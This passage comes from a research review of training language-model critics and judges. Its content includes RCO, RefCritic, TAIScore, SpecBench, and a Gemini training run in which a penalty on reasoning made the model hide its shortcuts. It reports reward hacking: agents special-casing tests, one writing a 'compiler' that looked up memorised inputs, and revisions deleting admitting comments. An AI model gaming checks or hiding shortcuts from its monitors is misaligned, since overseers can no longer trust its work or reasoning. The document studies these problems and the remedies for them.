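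| Trained with the 8B critic, or with an untrained 120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Trained with a co-evolving critic, or with a fixed one | 36 | 8 | 5 |

Margins this large make it unlikely that the model had mainly learned to raise the judge's score without improving the work. However, the students rated only finished models, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether quality had peaked earlier in training. They also did not rate the variant most likely to exploit the judge, in which the critic's only reward came from the judge preferring the revision.

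### What a critic learns when revisions earn its reward

Most of the methods so far keep the critic fixed. An obvious way to train it as well is to reward it when the revisions that follow its critiques succeed. But several kinds of critique can earn that reward. In the counting problem, the critic might diagnose the error ("You counted the multiples of 15 twice") or give the answer ("The answer is 47"). If a model judges the revision, "State that you have checked every step" might work too. Suppose the revising model gets the problem right 80% of the time after the diagnosis and 99% of the time after receiving the answer. A critic rewarded only for success will then learn to give the answer.

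Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used this kind of reward in a method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). For each first answer, a critic writes four critiques, and the model that wrote the answer makes five revisions from each. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the first answer twice, once in each order. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critique's reward is the average of these ten scores, with no direct rating of the critique itself.

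The next table shows the results of revision with Llama-3-8B as the critic. The GPT-4 column covers five kinds of task. The last two columns give accuracy on two sets of maths problems, where the answers before revision scored 42.1% and 17.1%.

| Critic | GPT-4 prefers the revision | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B | 75.8% | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| 8B trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
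| 8B trained with RCO | 84.3% | 71.0% | 32.3% |
| Untrained 70B | 82.2% | 76.1% | 36.9% |

The maths results improved along with the judge's scores, so the critic had learned something useful, but it is unclear what. Several of the models making the revisions were older and weaker than the critic, and the untrained 70B critic, which can solve more of the problems itself, gave the best maths results. Both facts are consistent with a critic that passes on solutions. Human raters who preferred RCO's critiques often cited constructive suggestions or detailed revision steps, which fall somewhere between diagnosing the error and giving the answer.

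The human ratings also show that a critique's apparent quality is a poor guide to how much it improves the revision. On 200 examples, raters preferred RCO's critiques to the 70B model's by 50.5 percentage points, but preferred them to the critiques of a critic trained on critique preferences by only 8.5. For the resulting revisions, the two margins were nearly equal, at 19.5 and 20.5 points. On question answering, raters preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's but favored the revisions based on the untrained critic's advice by 17 to 15 out of 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

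### RefCritic and the problem of handed-over answers

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a maths critic 1 point for correctly judging whether a solution is right. The critic also receives a constant $\lambda$ times the share of eight revisions that reach the known answer, but only if it correctly judged the original solution wrong. Neither part of the reward depends on a judge's preferences.

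Before reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model. They knew that critics leak answers, so they first screened out critiques that risked giving away the solution. However, the reward used in reinforcement learning has no term for leakage. Although the critic does not see the reference answer, it may work out the answer itself and include it in its advice.

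Accuracy after revision, in per cent, shows what each stage added. The critic and the model it advised were both based on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Critic's training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then rewards for verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more rewards for verdicts | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or then rewards for verdicts and revisions | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

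Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts on AIME25 from 51.8% to 80.6% but barely changed the revisions. Tang and colleagues found that these critics often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning and gave vague advice. Adding the revision reward raised scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points more than the same amount of extra training on verdicts. For a critic based on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the second stage changed scores by −0.7 to +1.2 points. So most of the improvement came from learning to judge solutions, and the revision reward, which might encourage leaking, contributed little.

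Some evidence also suggests that the critic does diagnose errors. On ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step in a solution, the Qwen critic's score rose from 49.7 to 68.0, although its training included no step-level labels. But its output also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which is long enough to solve the problem from scratch. A critic could both solve the problem and diagnose the error, by comparing the given solution with its own and then passing on the parts that differ.

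A revision that copies its answer from the critique teaches the model little about how to find that answer. One way to check whether a critique explains the error or just gives the answer would be to use it on a variant of the problem. Suppose the problem is to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The critique "You counted the multiples of 15 twice" would still help if the range were extended to 200, but "the answer is 47" would not. A trainer could even base the critic's reward on how well the critique works on the variant, but this would require variants with known answers.

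### Critics that train alongside the model

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues designed a reward, TAIScore, to test whether the critique caused the improvement. A judge reads the question, the first answer, the critique and the revision together, then gives a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the model followed it, and whether the aspect it criticized improved.

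They compared this with simpler rewards. The first column of figures gives the immediate gain on WritingBench when Qwen3-8B revised its answers using each critic. The other two columns give scores for first answers after DPO. The HelloBench scores cover only its creative-writing part.

| Critic | Gain from revising | WritingBench | HelloBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
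| Reward if the critique looks good | 1.90 | 75.2 | 49.8 |
| Reward if the revision wins | 2.11 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| TAIScore | 2.78 | 76.0 | 53.8 |

Training the critic along with the model in three alternating rounds raised the TAIScore results from 72.3 and 39.1 to 76.7 and 54.6.

The critic that only had to produce winning revisions scored low on HelloBench, which uses a different judge from the one used in training. The critic may have adapted to its training judge, but this is far from certain because WritingBench does not show the same pattern.

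Asking the model to revise without a critique raised the score by 0.97 points, about a third of the immediate gain with a matching critique, so most of the gain depended on the critique. A critique of some other answer raised the score by only 0.55 points. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues also checked the reward by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions. It agreed with the original judge on the best of four candidates for 89.5% of the prompts. This makes it less likely that the results reflect one judge's quirks, but two model judges can share a weakness.

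TAIScore might train the critic to suggest changes that are easy to make and easy to see. Its judge is shown both the critique and the revision, and explicitly considers whether the model followed the critique. The GPT-3.5 judge whose scores became too high had a similar setup. The DPO pairs are safer because the judge that selects them is not shown the critique.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares agents' second attempts with and without a critic's advice, at early, middle and late stages of training, on online shopping and simulated science tasks. Attempts with advice gained considerably more reward, and the advantage was largest late in training. The researchers take this as a sign that the critic keeps improving, but it may also be because trained policies tend to become less varied, so trying again without advice helps them less. The comparison also measures reward on the task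 at hand, so it doesn't show how much the agent retains without the critic.

### The penalty that reached the reasoning

Feedback can also change what a model shows without much changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

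During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, as measured by Google's count of related terms, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less.

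The run involved neither critiques nor revisions, so this is only an analogy, but a critique can create similar pressure. Suppose a program contains a special case for a faulty test, with a comment admitting it, and the critic objects to the comment. The quickest revision is to delete the comment and keep the special case. A judge that relies on such comments to detect special cases will score the revision higher, and training will then reinforce the concealment. Several methods also instruct the model not to mention the critique. They have good reason to, but the instruction removes clues that a human reader could have used.

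### What the remedies can and cannot do

Checkable rewards are the strongest protection, because flattery does not make a wrong answer correct. But they do not determine which of several correct answers the critique will favour, and they are only as good as the check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests and revise their code as often as their budget allowed. Hidden tests then combined the same features in ways the written specification required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining, grouping and selecting separately, and the hidden tests used them together.

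The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's success rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 points lower. The gap grew with the size of the program, and in the worst tenth of runs it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although much of it probably comes from ordinary bugs that keep the parts from working together.

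No weights changed in these experiments either, and the feedback came from a program. More rounds of revision did not close the gap, and in several settings they made the worst cases worse. A critic that quotes a failing test makes it easy to write a repair for that test alone, so a trainer should keep some tests out of the critiques and score revisions on those.

People most often suggest a separate judge as the remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments, the policies learned to exploit the small judges even though the judges were separate models. Yu and colleagues tried several judges for RCO, including the critic itself. With every judge except the least accurate one, GPT-4 preferred the revisions in 82% to 84% of comparisons, so self-judgement did about as well as a separate model. But their critics learned from a fixed set of critiques and revisions. A judge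 with different weaknesses might matter more in long online training, where the policy can keep searching for errors its judge doesn't detect. The experiments with reasoning judges suggest that a more careful judge at least delays the decline.

The judge should see only the question and one answer, in the same format for first answers and revisions, without the critique or any sign of which answer it is scoring. This separation adds almost no overhead. Pan and colleagues' results support it, since GPT-3.5's scores agreed well with people's once it could not see the dialogue. Separation removes the credit a judge might give a revision for following the critique, and much of the error that enters through the first-answer baseline. It does not remove flaws that the judge has in any context, such as a bias toward long answers, and those are the flaws that training can exploit.

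Human audits are the only remedy here that measures the intended quality directly, but small ones can detect only large effects. If people prefer one model's answers 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it, while a 55% preference requires close to 800. The 50 prompts in the TAIScore study were ample for a result of 42 to 3, but an audit of that size would probably miss a slow decline between two checkpoints. In training against the reasoning judges, quality rose and then fell while the reward stayed high, so an audit halfway through training could find no problem with a model that later gets worse. The raters should compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one, using first answers written without a critique.
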